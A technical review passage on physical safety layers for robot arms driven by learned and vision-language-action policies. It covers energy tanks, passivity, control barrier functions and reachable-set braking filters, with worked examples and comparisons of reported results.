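*PaCo-VLA* (2026) places an energy tank between a vision-language-action model and its arm. The model proposes values for the controller's virtual mass, damping and stiffness. Ordinary code first clips each value to a permitted range and ensures enough damping for the change in mass. The tank then limits how much of the remaining change takes effect. If the tank has only 40% of the required energy available, the controller makes about 40% of the change.

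At every step, the code refills this tank with the energy that the controller's damper has removed, up to a maximum level. With 80 N·s/m of damping, the arm would return 20 W to the tank at 0.5 m/s, enough to refill a 0.5 J tank in 25 ms. The robot can therefore work for hours without emptying the tank, but the tank now limits only the size of a single burst of energy and no longer the total spent on a task.

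An energy tank doesn't always keep real hardware passive. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) tested a tank with a 1 J limit on a robot with variable stiffness. The robot moved fast at start-up and chattered when its virtual spring was under tension. It produced 0.036 J more energy than passivity allows at start-up, and 1.17 J more in an impact test. The excess from the impact could accelerate the running arm from rest to 0.76 m/s. Another established method, which monitors the energy flow as the robot runs, had similar excesses of 0.033 J and 1.01 J. The paper proposes a competing design, so its tank may not have been tuned as carefully as possible, but real motors evidently still need to be measured even when passivity has been proved for an ideal one.

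### A maze the robot can't see

*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of an energy tank around a learned contact policy. The robot had to get through a maze without seeing it, so it was bound to touch the walls. The contact force was not to exceed 40 N.

The policy could change the controller's stiffness while running. At deployment, the tank started with 6 J, and a flow limit capped its output at 0.5 W. The increase from 300 to 1,000 N/m described above would use about a seventh of this energy and take at least 1.75 seconds. When the tank was empty, the layer froze the stiffness at its current value. It did not cut the torque, so the arm didn't go limp, but the existing spring kept pulling.

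Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with and without energy constraints, running each with and without the passivity layer. They ran 100 test episodes for each of three random seeds. Without the layer, the policy trained without energy constraints easily exceeded the energy limit, even though it had completed the task well in training. The layer kept the energy within the limit. In *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Zhang (2026) writes that the layer enforces stability, while training with energy constraints makes the policy more energy-efficient.

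The layer played no part in training, and there is a good case for adding it only afterwards. If a filter corrects every excessive command before the robot carries it out, training registers only the harmless outcome and does nothing to discourage such commands. The policy then depends on the filter, which has to intervene constantly. If training instead allows excessive energy use but penalises it, the policy can learn to stay within the budget, and the filter seldom has to intervene at deployment. In the pendulum experiment, the tank's interruptions slowed learning, which also favours leaving the layer out of training. The argument is strongest in simulation, where an excessive command breaks nothing.

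They also ran the policies on a real robot. The policy trained without energy constraints failed in one of three runs because it used excessive force. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the 95% confidence interval extends from about 1% to 91%. Even so, a single failure raises the question of whether a robot can exceed a force limit while the passivity layer is working.

The paper's text describes the policy in this run as remaining passive thanks to the layer, but the caption of the corresponding figure describes it as non-passive. If the text is right, the robot pressed too hard while the layer was working, but if the caption is right, we can learn little from the failure about a working layer.

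An energy tank does not by itself limit the force of a static contact. Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the policy has put the target 5 cm behind a wall of the maze. The arm presses on the wall with 50 N, which is over the limit. Because the arm is still and the stiffness is constant, the motors do no mechanical work and draw no energy from the tank. The arm can press like this for as long as the policy leaves the target there, whether the tank is full or empty.

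### Why passive isn't the same as safe

Zanella and colleagues warn at the end of their paper that safety and passivity "are distinct concepts", although people sometimes treat them as equivalent. Passivity prevents growing oscillation, but it doesn't limit the force of a steady push.

A small amount of energy does not always mean a small injury. If a robot holds a needle that meets 5 N of resistance, half a joule is enough to push it in by 10 cm. A padded gripper with the same energy might leave no mark.

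A robot can also be safe without being passive. A walking robot has to add energy with every step, so a strict energy budget would eventually stop it, no matter how safely it walked. Zanella and colleagues give periodic locomotion as a reason to look beyond passive designs.

In their survey of learning for contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues treat contact force as the primary measure of safety. They recommend limiting the force itself, its rate of increase, and the impulse it delivers over time, possibly with stricter values for fragile surfaces. Energy limits complement these force limits.

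### From joules to newtons

Some designers hope to limit force by limiting energy. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to pick small objects out of a person's palm, where contact with the hand is hard to avoid. The aim was to keep the force on the hand below 50 N.

A trained policy chose small displacements of the gripper, which the software converted to a velocity. A safety layer then limited the kinetic energy:

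$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \le 0.30\ \text{J}$$

For the mass used, 0.93 kg, the layer amounts to a speed limit of 0.80 m/s. It scales down faster commands without changing their direction. Unlike an energy tank, it doesn't track how much energy the robot has already used, so the robot can use any amount during a task as long as it stays within the speed limit.

Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy limit also bounds the force, because the force depends on how quickly the gripper's momentum changes. But the limit applies only to the momentum, and the time it takes to stop depends on what the gripper hits. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, it absorbs all the energy E at its greatest compression, and the peak force is

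$$F = \sqrt{2Ek}$$

At 0.30 J, the peak force stays below 50 N only if the stiffness k is less than about 4,200 N/m. The force is lower if the hand is free to move, because some of the energy then goes into pushing the hand along rather than compressing it. For the 0.5 kg hand in the simulation, only 35% of the energy goes into compression.

| Contact stiffness | Peak force, hand against a table | Peak force, hand free to move |
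|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N/m | 24 N | 14 N |
| 4,200 N/m | 50 N | 30 N |
| 10,000 N/m | 77 N | 46 N |
| 50,000 N/m | 173 N | 102 N |

Getting from 0.30 J to 50 N therefore requires an unstated assumption about the softest part of the contact. The argument also depends on the effective mass of the arm and gripper. If that mass were 3 kg instead of 0.93 kg, the kinetic energy at 0.80 m/s would be 0.97 J, over three times the intended limit.

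The argument doesn't cover sustained pressure. The robot follows its targets by position control, so if a hand blocks the gripper, the controller can keep pushing harder while the gripper stands still. The gripper's kinetic energy is then zero, which is within the limit no matter how much force it applies.

The measured forces were nevertheless low. In 360 handovers with twelve people and five objects, the force never reached 10 N, and it stayed under 7 N in 95% of them. The safety layer was on every time, so the trials can't separate its contribution from the policy's, but the policy was probably the main reason the forces were low. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the hand produced forces above 50 N in 52% of episodes, while the final version, trained with penalties for force and jerky movement, did so in only 0.2%. The participants were also told to act cautiously, and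 some adjusted their hands to help the robot. In a separate set of 30 reaching trials, the robot stopped within a centimetre of its goal only half the time.

Those results are good evidence that a carefully trained robot can take a screw from a cooperative person. They are much weaker evidence that the force is bounded, because a bound must hold even when the policy behaves badly and the hand is in the wrong place.

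### Half a joule for the running arm

The arm from the running example starts from rest with a budget of 0.5 J, and energy it returns is not added back. Its speed can't exceed 0.5 m/s, since the policy has no other source of energy. If the arm is pressing against something that yields at 40 N, the policy can push it 12.5 mm before the budget runs out. Both limits apply throughout the workspace, including inside the forbidden region.

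On its own, the tank is poor at keeping the arm out of the region, worse than even the soft 2,000 N/m spring wall. The policy can use all 0.5 J on the approach, so that the arm reaches the boundary at 0.5 m/s with the tank empty. The motors then switch off, and the arm coasts into the region with only friction to stop it.

The tank is useful, however, when combined with that wall. With the wall alone, the arm went in by 50 mm because the policy kept adding energy on the way. With a shared energy budget for the approach and the push, the arm can bring at most 0.5 J to the wall, which the spring absorbs within 22 mm.

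| Protection | Depth past the boundary |
|---|---|
| Tank only, budget spent on the approach | no limit except friction |
| 2,000 N/m wall only | 50 mm |
| Wall, with a fresh 0.5 J at the boundary | 32 mm |
| Wall, with 0.5 J for approach and push together | 22 mm |

The 50 mm figure also assumes that the arm reaches the wall at 0.5 m/s. Without a speed limit, a policy that pushes with 40 N over a 20 cm run-up would reach it at 2 m/s. With the tank, the depth depends only on the energy budget and the wall's stiffness. This assumes instead that the arm starts at rest and that neither gravity nor a person adds energy.

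To work with a virtual barrier, the energy budget must cover only the policy's share of the force. If the code cuts the total force when the budget runs out, it disables the barrier along with the policy, just when the arm is moving fastest. The barrier and the brakes need to stay outside the budget, with their own passivity arguments.

A budget of 0.5 J is far below the 11 J that the simulated robot needed for an average button-pushing action, so a useful robot would need frequent top-ups. Each top-up lets the policy use another 0.5 J. To keep the 22 mm figure, the code must check before each top-up that the arm has come to rest outside the region.

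## Control barrier functions on vision-language-action robots

An energy tank limits how much work the policy can do, but not where the arm goes. A control barrier function (CBF) keeps the arm out of a region by limiting how fast it may approach. Software checks each command from the policy against that limit and replaces any command that exceeds it with the nearest one within it. Several groups have recently added such filters to VLAs, and in every case a neural network supplies part of the geometry the filter relies on.

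### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A CBF is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the arm in the running example, h can simply be the distance d to the boundary. The CBF condition limits how fast h may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant, measured per second, that the engineer chooses. If the arm approaches at speed v, the distance falls at that rate, so the condition becomes

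$$v \le \alpha d$$

With α at 10 per second, the arm may approach at 0.5 m/s when it is 50 mm away and at 0.1 m/s when it is 10 mm away. At the boundary it may not approach at all. An arm that always moves at the limit follows

$$d(t) = d(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

The arm's distance from the barrier shrinks to a tenth of its value every 0.23 seconds but never reaches zero, and a slower arm stays farther away. An arm that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance.

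The arm has to brake to follow the limit. Its deceleration is αv, which is 5 m/s² at 0.5 m/s, so the 4 kg arm needs 20 N of braking force. The motors can supply 80 N, which is enough for speeds up to 2 m/s. A faster arm needs a smaller α or a separate cap on its speed. The skull-surgery robot's slow zone used the same proportional rule, but without a check that the motors could follow it.

The filter also brings back an arm that is already inside the forbidden region, which a plastic wall would not do. If the arm is 10 mm inside, h is negative and the condition requires the arm to leave at 0.1 m/s or faster.

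### Choosing the nearest permitted command

Suppose the policy commands a velocity. The filter looks for the permitted velocity u that differs least from it:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{policy} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot u \ge -\alpha h$$

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest. Minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints is a quadratic program, and a computer can often solve a small one in a few milliseconds or less.

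Along one axis, the filter returns the smaller of the policy's speed and αd. In three dimensions, it removes only the excess motion towards the boundary. If the arm is 20 mm from a flat wall and the policy commands 0.5 m/s inwards and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter returns 0.2 m/s inwards and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

With one boundary, the correction has the same algebraic form as in the harmonic-field filter, but the CBF doesn't require progress towards a goal. A stationary arm always satisfies the CBF condition for a fixed obstacle, so the policy can wait, back away or try again.

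The program has one constraint for each boundary and solves them all together. In the sharp corner, separate corrections pushed the skull-surgery robot's tool through the floor. Given the same command there, the program returns zero velocity, because any velocity closer to the command would cross at least one of the two planes.

### Building in the braking distance

The speed limit makes the arm slow down from 50 mm away, although the motors could stop it in 6.25 mm. It also assumes that the arm moves at the commanded velocity. For a policy that commands forces, an engineer can build the arm's momentum into h:

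$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here a is the hardest braking the motors can manage, 80/4 = 20 m/s². The function h is now the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Putting it into the CBF condition gives a limit on the inward force F:

$$F \le F_{max}\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

When h reaches zero, the force limit is −80 N, or full braking. With α at 100 per second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s can receive the policy's full 40 N until it is 13.75 mm from the boundary. The limit then falls steeply and reaches full braking at 6.25 mm.

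Like the virtual wall, the filter also has to allow for the policy's 40 N push in the time until it next acts:

| Time between decisions | Stopping distance from 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 7 mm |
| 20 ms | 24 mm |
| 50 ms | 63 mm |

The last row matters because several of the VLA filters below run at 20 decisions a second.

This version depends on knowing the mass, whereas the speed limit hardly does. If the gripper holds a 2 kg object that the model leaves out, the motors need 9.4 mm to stop the arm, which ends up about 3 mm inside the region.

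The function h can describe quantities other than distance. *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (2022) applies the method to contact force, which an energy tank does not limit when the arm presses without moving. The engineer specifies a desired pose and a maximum force, and the controller needs only joint positions and force readings from the end of the arm.

### What the theorem assumes

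Singletary and colleagues state the theorem for any controller that satisfies the condition and varies smoothly enough, whatever network it uses. The theorem still relies on assumptions about the rest of the robot.

- The model must predict how a command changes h. Most VLA filters choose a velocity and leave the forces to a lower controller, which follows it imperfectly. Barjini, Bahari and Mattila (2026), in *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions*, tightened the limit by a measured bound on this error. If the running arm could exceed its commanded speed by 0.05 m/s, the limit would become 10d − 0.05, and the arm would have to stop 5 mm early.
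- The estimate of the state must be right. If the software places the boundary 10 mm too far away, the arm may go 10 mm into the region without breaking any rule the software can check.
- The condition must hold at every instant. A real filter holds its command between decisions. At 10 per second and 20 decisions a second, one command can use up half of the remaining distance.
- The motors must be able to produce the required motion.

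Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint. Suppose a hand is 10 mm in front of the arm and moving towards it at 0.3 m/s. With α at 10 per second, the arm must retreat at 0.2 m/s or more. If a shelf is 10 mm behind the arm, the arm may retreat at no more than 0.1 m/s. The program then has no solution, and the theorem does not determine what the arm should do.

Designers choose different fallbacks for when the filter cannot meet its constraints. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) commands an emergency stop, while the one in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) executes the policy's original command and logs the event. Stopping would not prevent a collision with an approaching hand, but the policy's command could drive the arm into the hand faster. Passing the command through therefore removes the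 filter's protection when the constraints are hardest to meet.

### Repulsive fields and CBFs on the same course

Singletary and colleagues tested a repulsive field and a CBF on the two-obstacle course. The repulsive field failed at some settings. With the CBF, the simulated robot reached its goal safely and without oscillation at every value of α they tried, and it stayed closer to its original path.

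A repulsive field pushes on the robot whenever the robot is in range, even if it is already moving away, while a CBF changes a command only if it would break the limit. On the running arm, the field that stopped the arm in time also held it about 24 mm from the boundary. A CBF lets the arm work right up to the boundary if it moves slowly.

To prove that repulsive fields are a special case, they turned the field's energy U into a barrier:

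$$h = \frac{1}{1 + U} - \delta$$

The energy grows without limit at the obstacle, so the fraction falls to zero there. Subtracting the small constant δ makes h reach zero slightly before contact. An engineer can therefore keep an existing field to describe the danger and use the quadratic program to determine when to intervene. In the paper's example, this hybrid passed closer to the obstacles than the original field and oscillated less.

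They also flew a quadrotor with onboard sensing and concluded that CBFs outperform potential fields. One of them, Aaron Ames, helped to develop CBFs. In the simulated course, the desired motion came from a simple pull towards the goal, not from a learned policy. A CBF can also leave a robot stuck. If the goal lies straight behind a flat wall, the filter removes the whole command towards the wall, and nothing moves the robot sideways.

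### The same calculation as a felt force

A CBF can be used to create a haptic fixture as well as to filter commands. *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes software that computes the safe command nearest to a drone pilot's own and turns the difference into a force on the pilot's hand. Twelve people flew a simulated drone through a hallway with this feedback, with feedback from an older method, and with no feedback. The CBF feedback helped them fly safely and reduced their reported workload without making them less efficient.

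Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, write the force as

$$F_{hand} = k_f\,(u_{safe} - u_{pilot})$$

where k_f sets its strength. The drone still follows the pilot's command. The safe command exists only inside the software, so the theorem doesn't cover the drone's motion, and the pilot can push through.

For vehicles that respond to acceleration commands, they use a version of the condition with two constants:

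$$\ddot h \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot h$$

Applied to the running arm with h = d, it limits the inward force to

$$F \le m\,(k_1 d - k_2 v)$$

With k₁ at 100 and k₂ at 20, the right-hand side equals the force from a 400 N/m spring and an 80 N·s/m damper that would pull the arm to the boundary without overshoot. At 50 mm from the boundary and 0.5 m/s, it is −20 N, the same braking force as before. Although the formula resembles a virtual wall, its result is an upper limit on the policy's force and is not added to it.

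A resisting force inherits the CBF guarantee only if it always cancels the whole unsafe part of the command, which makes it a command filter. If the policy pushes inwards with 40 N and the safe command is −20 N, the difference is −60 N. Adding all of it to the policy's push leaves −20 N, as a command filter would. Adding half of it leaves 10 N inwards, and the arm speeds up towards the region. If the software sends the force to a hand controller that nobody is holding, the arm gets the full 40 N.

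In Zhang and Tron's system, a pilot replays a recorded flight and marks the force they would have preferred, and the software adjusts k₁ and k₂ to match. Tuning by preference suits a force that advises a person, but in a filter the same constants determine how hard the arm must brake, so the engineer has to check them against the motors' limits.

### A vision-language model names the obstacle

A VLA receives images, while a CBF needs shapes and positions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS to bridge the two, and describe it as the first to combine CBFs with VLAs. It finds the obstacle in four steps:

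1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. A detection network finds that object in the image.
3. Depth cameras supply points on its surface, and ordinary code discards outliers and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.
4. A quadratic program keeps this ellipsoid apart from another around the gripper.

The barrier h is the gap between the obstacle's ellipsoid and a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. The software turns the plane as the arm moves so that h doesn't underestimate the gap between the two ellipsoids. Solving the optimization program takes 0.36 ms per step, under 2% of the control cycle.

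Hu and colleagues also built a test set, SafeLIBERO, by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a common robot benchmark. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes for the VLA π0.5 from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm knocked obstacles into its own way less often.

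Agarwal later ran AEGIS as a baseline, and so did Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*. Their results are close to the original ones:

| Test | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Agarwal | 16.6% | 69.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% | 73.0% |

The benefit is therefore easy to reproduce, at least in simulation, but it is uneven. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that in the tasks that vary the target object, AEGIS's collision-free rate ranges from 32% in one scenario to 100% in two others.

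The AEGIS theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The software can violate this assumption because it discards the 20% of points furthest from the obstacle's centre before fitting the ellipsoid, and those points may include a real part of the obstacle, such as a handle or spout.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception and to parts of the arm the filter doesn't guard, rather than to the control method. Later results only partly support this. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the obstacle's true name, and 27% of episodes still had a collision. Agarwal gave a similar gripper-only filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion, which reduced collisions from 31.3% to 21.9%. Also guarding more of the arm reduced them to 14.4%. The remaining collisions must have other causes, such as the unguarded elbow,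 the gaps between decisions or a lower controller that doesn't follow its commands exactly.

On a real Franka arm, AEGIS avoided obstacles that the bare policy hit, but Hu and colleagues give no count of trials.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start of an episode. Park and colleagues argue that a vision-language model is too slow to run at every step, and use the policy itself instead. Their filter, KNOWS, uses an attention head, a component of the network that weights some parts of an image more heavily than others. In π0.5, a few heads concentrate their weight on the object the policy is about to approach.

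At the start, a segmentation network outlines every movable object and the software fits an ellipsoid to each. It then tracks their centres at every step. The filter treats the object with the most attention for its size as the target and all others as obstacles. If no object clearly has the most, it treats them all as obstacles. Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms, but the whole filter takes 49 ms of a 50 ms cycle.

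They compared KNOWS with a simplified version of AEGIS that received the obstacle's true outline at the start and never updated it. The table averages their collision rates over the four groups of tasks:

| Obstacle | No filter | Fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Still, in the path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The update accounts for nearly all the difference with moving obstacles. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS collided more often than its competitor in seven of the eight comparisons, but the competitor had information that no real robot would have.

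Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical margin rather than a formal certificate because it merges two conditions for separating the ellipsoids into one. This may understate what the barrier guarantees, since some plane does separate the ellipsoids if the merged condition holds. The safety argument is weaker elsewhere, because each step uses a linear approximation, the shapes never change after the start, and the proof doesn't cover the lower-level controller.

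Agarwal's filter follows the obstacle without another network. It uses optical flow to track points on the obstacle's surface from image to image, and shifts the ellipsoid to match. It updates the position every quarter of a second. The test obstacles moved at 50 mm/s, or 12.5 mm between updates. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm.

Across five kinds of obstacle motion and a stationary case, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. These figures count any disturbance that moved the obstacle by more than a millimetre. Recorded contact between the robot and the obstacle fell from 53.9% of episodes to 13.2%. In tests on a small real arm, a person carried the hazard by hand, so its path varied. The robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

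Agarwal proves the guarantee only for a fixed obstacle, exact geometry and continuous control. The tests used moving obstacles, estimated geometry and commands held for 50 ms, so Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

### The whole arm and whatever it holds

VLPSA, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, doesn't need to name an obstacle. Depth sensors mark which cells of a three-dimensional grid contain something, and the software computes h by solving Poisson's equation:

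$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2} = f, \qquad f < 0$$

It sets h to zero on every obstacle surface. In two dimensions, h looks like a rubber sheet pinned down along the obstacles and pushed up from below, so it is positive everywhere between them. If f were zero, this would be Laplace's equation. The flat spots that caused problems for the harmonic-field filter are harmless here because h is positive there, so a CBF for fixed obstacles allows any motion at those points.

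The filter checks hundreds of points spread over the arm's surface, each with its own constraint, and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between the points. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around that object. The guarantee provably extends to the object if the object stays inside its assumed outline and doesn't start in contact with anything. An object lying on a table breaks the second condition, so the filter first has to move it into the safe set.

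A fine grid is slow. With 1 cm cells over a 2.4 m cube, one cycle takes 262 ms. Wilkinson and colleagues used 3 cm cells for the whole space and 1 cm cells around the task, which cut the time to 8.5 ms.

| SafeLIBERO result | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | VLPSA without held object | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
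| Completed without collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% |

VLPSA avoided collisions more often than AEGIS mostly because it guards the held object. AEGIS completed more tasks overall, and the two completed about as many without a collision, so much of VLPSA's extra safety came from episodes in which the robot avoided collisions but didn't finish the task. The simulator also gave VLPSA noiseless perception.

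On a real Franka arm, π0.5 put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The lowest value of h stayed positive throughout. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software calculates h from its own map, and an object missing from the map wouldn't lower it. The map was also slightly out of date, because the software recomputed h 40 times a second and a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 25 mm between updates.

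### Which part is proved and which is learned

The proofs in all four designs start from an obstacle whose shape and position the software already has.

| Filter | Guarded parts | What the proof covers | What trained networks decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | Gripper and obstacle stay apart if the ellipsoids enclose them | Which object is the obstacle, and where it is in the image |
| KNOWS | Gripper | No formal guarantee claimed | The outline of every object, and which one is the target |
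| VLPSA | Whole arm and held object | No contact if the map misses nothing and the arm follows its commands | Which objects the robot may touch |
| Multi-link filter | Gripper, wrist and forearm | The modelled shapes stay apart if the obstacle is fixed and all data are exact | Which object is the obstacle, and where it is at the start |

As the table also shows, if the networks overlook an object, AEGIS and the multi-link filter leave it unprotected, and so does KNOWS if the segmentation network misses it. VLPSA treats whatever its depth sensors detect as an obstacle unless a network marks it as something to pick up. An overlooked object then stops the robot from doing its task, which is usually better than leaving the object unprotected.

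Training can also reduce collisions without any filter. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations and tested them among table clutter, moving obstacles and human hands. In the easiest clutter tests, the trained π0.5 collided in 2.7% of episodes, and in 6.3% when the objects were rearranged. Around unfamiliar objects held in a hand, it collided in 10%, while a conventional planner with full knowledge of the scene never did.

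These rates aren't directly comparable with those of the filtered robots, though they look far better. LIBERO-Safety has different scenes and ends an episode at the first violation, and its policies had been trained with obstacles, unlike the π0.5 in SafeLIBERO. Neither VLPSA nor the multi-link filter was tested on LIBERO-Safety, though both papers cite it, and the experiments with AEGIS and KNOWS also used SafeLIBERO. It is therefore still unknown how much a filter adds to a policy that has already learned to avoid obstacles.

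### When the filter shares the policy's mistakes

A safety layer is most useful if it works when the policy fails. Suppose the policy misjudges a scene in 2% of episodes, and a separate check misses 5% of those. Both fail in 0.1% of episodes. If the check fails whenever the policy does, the figure is 2%, and the check has added nothing. (These rates are only an illustration.)

KNOWS is closer to the second case than the other filters are. If the instruction is to pick up a cup and the policy mistakes a glass vase for the cup, its attention settles on the vase, so the filter removes the vase from the list of obstacles. The quadratic program then lets the gripper hit the vase, even though it is working correctly.

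Park and colleagues have a reasonable case for their design. Every filter must exempt the target, or the robot could never pick anything up, so the system needs a way to identify the target. The policy's attention can be used to do this at every step with almost no extra computing, while a separate vision-language model's answer may be outdated. The filter becomes stricter when the attention is unclear. The results with moving obstacles also strongly favour this design.

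But one of their own findings adds to the concern. In 80 episodes, they recorded how strongly the attention head focused on the correct object early on. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the focus is stronger in the successful one 89% of the time. They present this as a useful sign of confidence and suggest that better policies will make better filters, but it also means that the signal tends to be worse when the policy fails. The filter guards everything if the attention is merely spread out, but it exempts the wrong object if the attention settles on it. The experiment doesn't show how often this second failure happens.

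A separate network is not fully independent either. The vision-language model in AEGIS receives the same instruction and views the same scene as the policy, so poor light or an ambiguous phrase can cause errors in both. In Agarwal's tests, a wrong name made the filter guard the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes, and these errors did not show up in the average collision rate. VLPSA's laser scanners depend less on lighting and not at all on the instruction, but a network still chooses which objects to remove from the map.

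An engineer can limit the damage by restricting what a network may exempt. Ordinary code can keep a person's side of the table in the forbidden region regardless of the network's attention, and allow exemptions only for objects on the robot's side. If the policy mistakes the vase for the cup, the vase may break, but the arm can't cross to the person's side.

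## Braking along the planned path: filters based on reachable sets

When a CBF filter corrects a command, the arm often leaves the policy's planned path. Another kind of command filter changes only the arm's speed along that path. At every tick, ordinary code computes everywhere the arm and any nearby people could reach in the next moments. The planned motion continues only while the arm can still stop before anyone could touch it. Otherwise, the arm brakes along the path.

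### Everywhere a hand could be

A reachable set contains every state that a system could get into within a given time. To compute this set for a person, the code needs only a measured position and a top speed, so it doesn't have to predict what the person intends to do. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) takes a top speed of 1.6 m/s from an industrial standard and applies it to every part of the body. Each part is enclosed in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) that grows in all directions at that speed. After 50 ms, a hand could be anywhere within 80 mm of its last position. To this distance, the code adds the sensors' error and how far the hand could have moved during their delay.

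The arm's reachable set is much smaller because the arm follows a known path at known speeds. The code encloses the planned motion of each link in capsules and adds a margin for the controller's largest tracking error. By this point, ordinary code has already turned the network's targets into a trajectory, so nothing the network computes during the next tick can move the arm outside the set.

Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so the code uses sets that are slightly too large. An oversized set can stop the arm when no collision is possible, but it can't make the check miss a possible collision. The code compares the two sets over short time intervals, so the arm may pass through a spot that a hand could reach only later.

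### Plan, check, then move or brake

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a filter for policies trained by reinforcement learning. In simplified form, each tick has three steps:

1. **Plan.** The code takes one tick of the planned motion and adds a complete stop along the same path.
2. **Check.** It computes the reachable sets from now until the end of that stop and looks for an overlap.
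3. **Execute or brake.** If there is no overlap, the arm carries out the tick of planned motion and the code stores the new stop. If there is one, the arm follows the stop stored earlier.

The code keeps trying while the arm brakes, and the arm speeds up again as soon as a new plan passes the check.

The safety argument is an induction over ticks. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. If it has a verified stop at the start of a tick, it also has one at the end, because it either gets a new stop from a plan that passes the check or uses the one it already has. The stored stop remains valid even though the person has moved since the check, because the check covered every movement the person could make before the arm came to rest.

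*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same argument to any robot that can always reach an "invariably safe state", such as a standstill.

The argument doesn't involve the network, but it holds only if nobody moves faster than the assumed speed and the arm tracks its path within the stated error. The sensors must also locate every body part, because a hand they miss has no reachable set and the arm won't brake for it. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system for this.

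Thumm and Althoff tested the filter on a simulated arm next to a simulated person who replayed recorded human motion. The policy chose a new target every 200 ms, and the filter checked the arm's motion every 4 ms. The arm hit the person dangerously in about 20% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. With the filter, the arm reached its goal in roughly 65% of episodes, about as often as without it.

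### How early the running arm must brake

At 0.5 m/s, the arm in the running example needs 6.25 mm to stop with its full 80 N. It also travels some distance before a check takes effect: 0.5 mm at a 1 ms tick and 10 mm at a 20 ms tick. If the hazard can move too, the gap must be at least

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vT + u\left(\frac{v}{a} + T + \tau\right)$$

where v is the arm's speed, a its deceleration (20 m/s²), T the time between checks, u the hazard's top speed and τ the age of the position measurement.

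| What the arm must stop for | Gap, check every 1 ms | Gap, check every 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed boundary | 6.75 mm | 16.25 mm |
| A hand at up to 1.6 m/s, current position | 48 mm | 88 mm |
| The same hand, position 50 ms old | 128 mm | 168 mm |

The braking-distance CBF needed 7 mm and 24 mm for a fixed boundary, because the policy could keep pushing with 40 N until the next decision. Here, the plan fixes the arm's speed for the whole tick, so the policy can't accelerate it.

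When a hand is nearby, most of the gap comes from the hand's assumed speed. The arm takes 25 ms to stop, and the hand could cover 40 mm in that time. A slower arm stops sooner, so it can work closer to the hand. With the arm moving at 0.1 m/s, a 1 ms tick and a current position, the gap shrinks from 48 mm to 10 mm.

Real motors also need time to build up their braking force. The joint limits that Thumm and Althoff set imply that reaching full deceleration takes 25 ms. The same gradual build-up would increase the example arm's stopping distance from 6.25 mm to about 12 mm.

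### Why a detour confuses an imitator

A safety filter can cause distribution shift. When it pushes the arm aside, the next camera image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the network's next command may be poor. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) describes this as a gap between p₀, the distribution of states in the demonstrations, and p_S, the distribution of states that the robot visits with the filter running.

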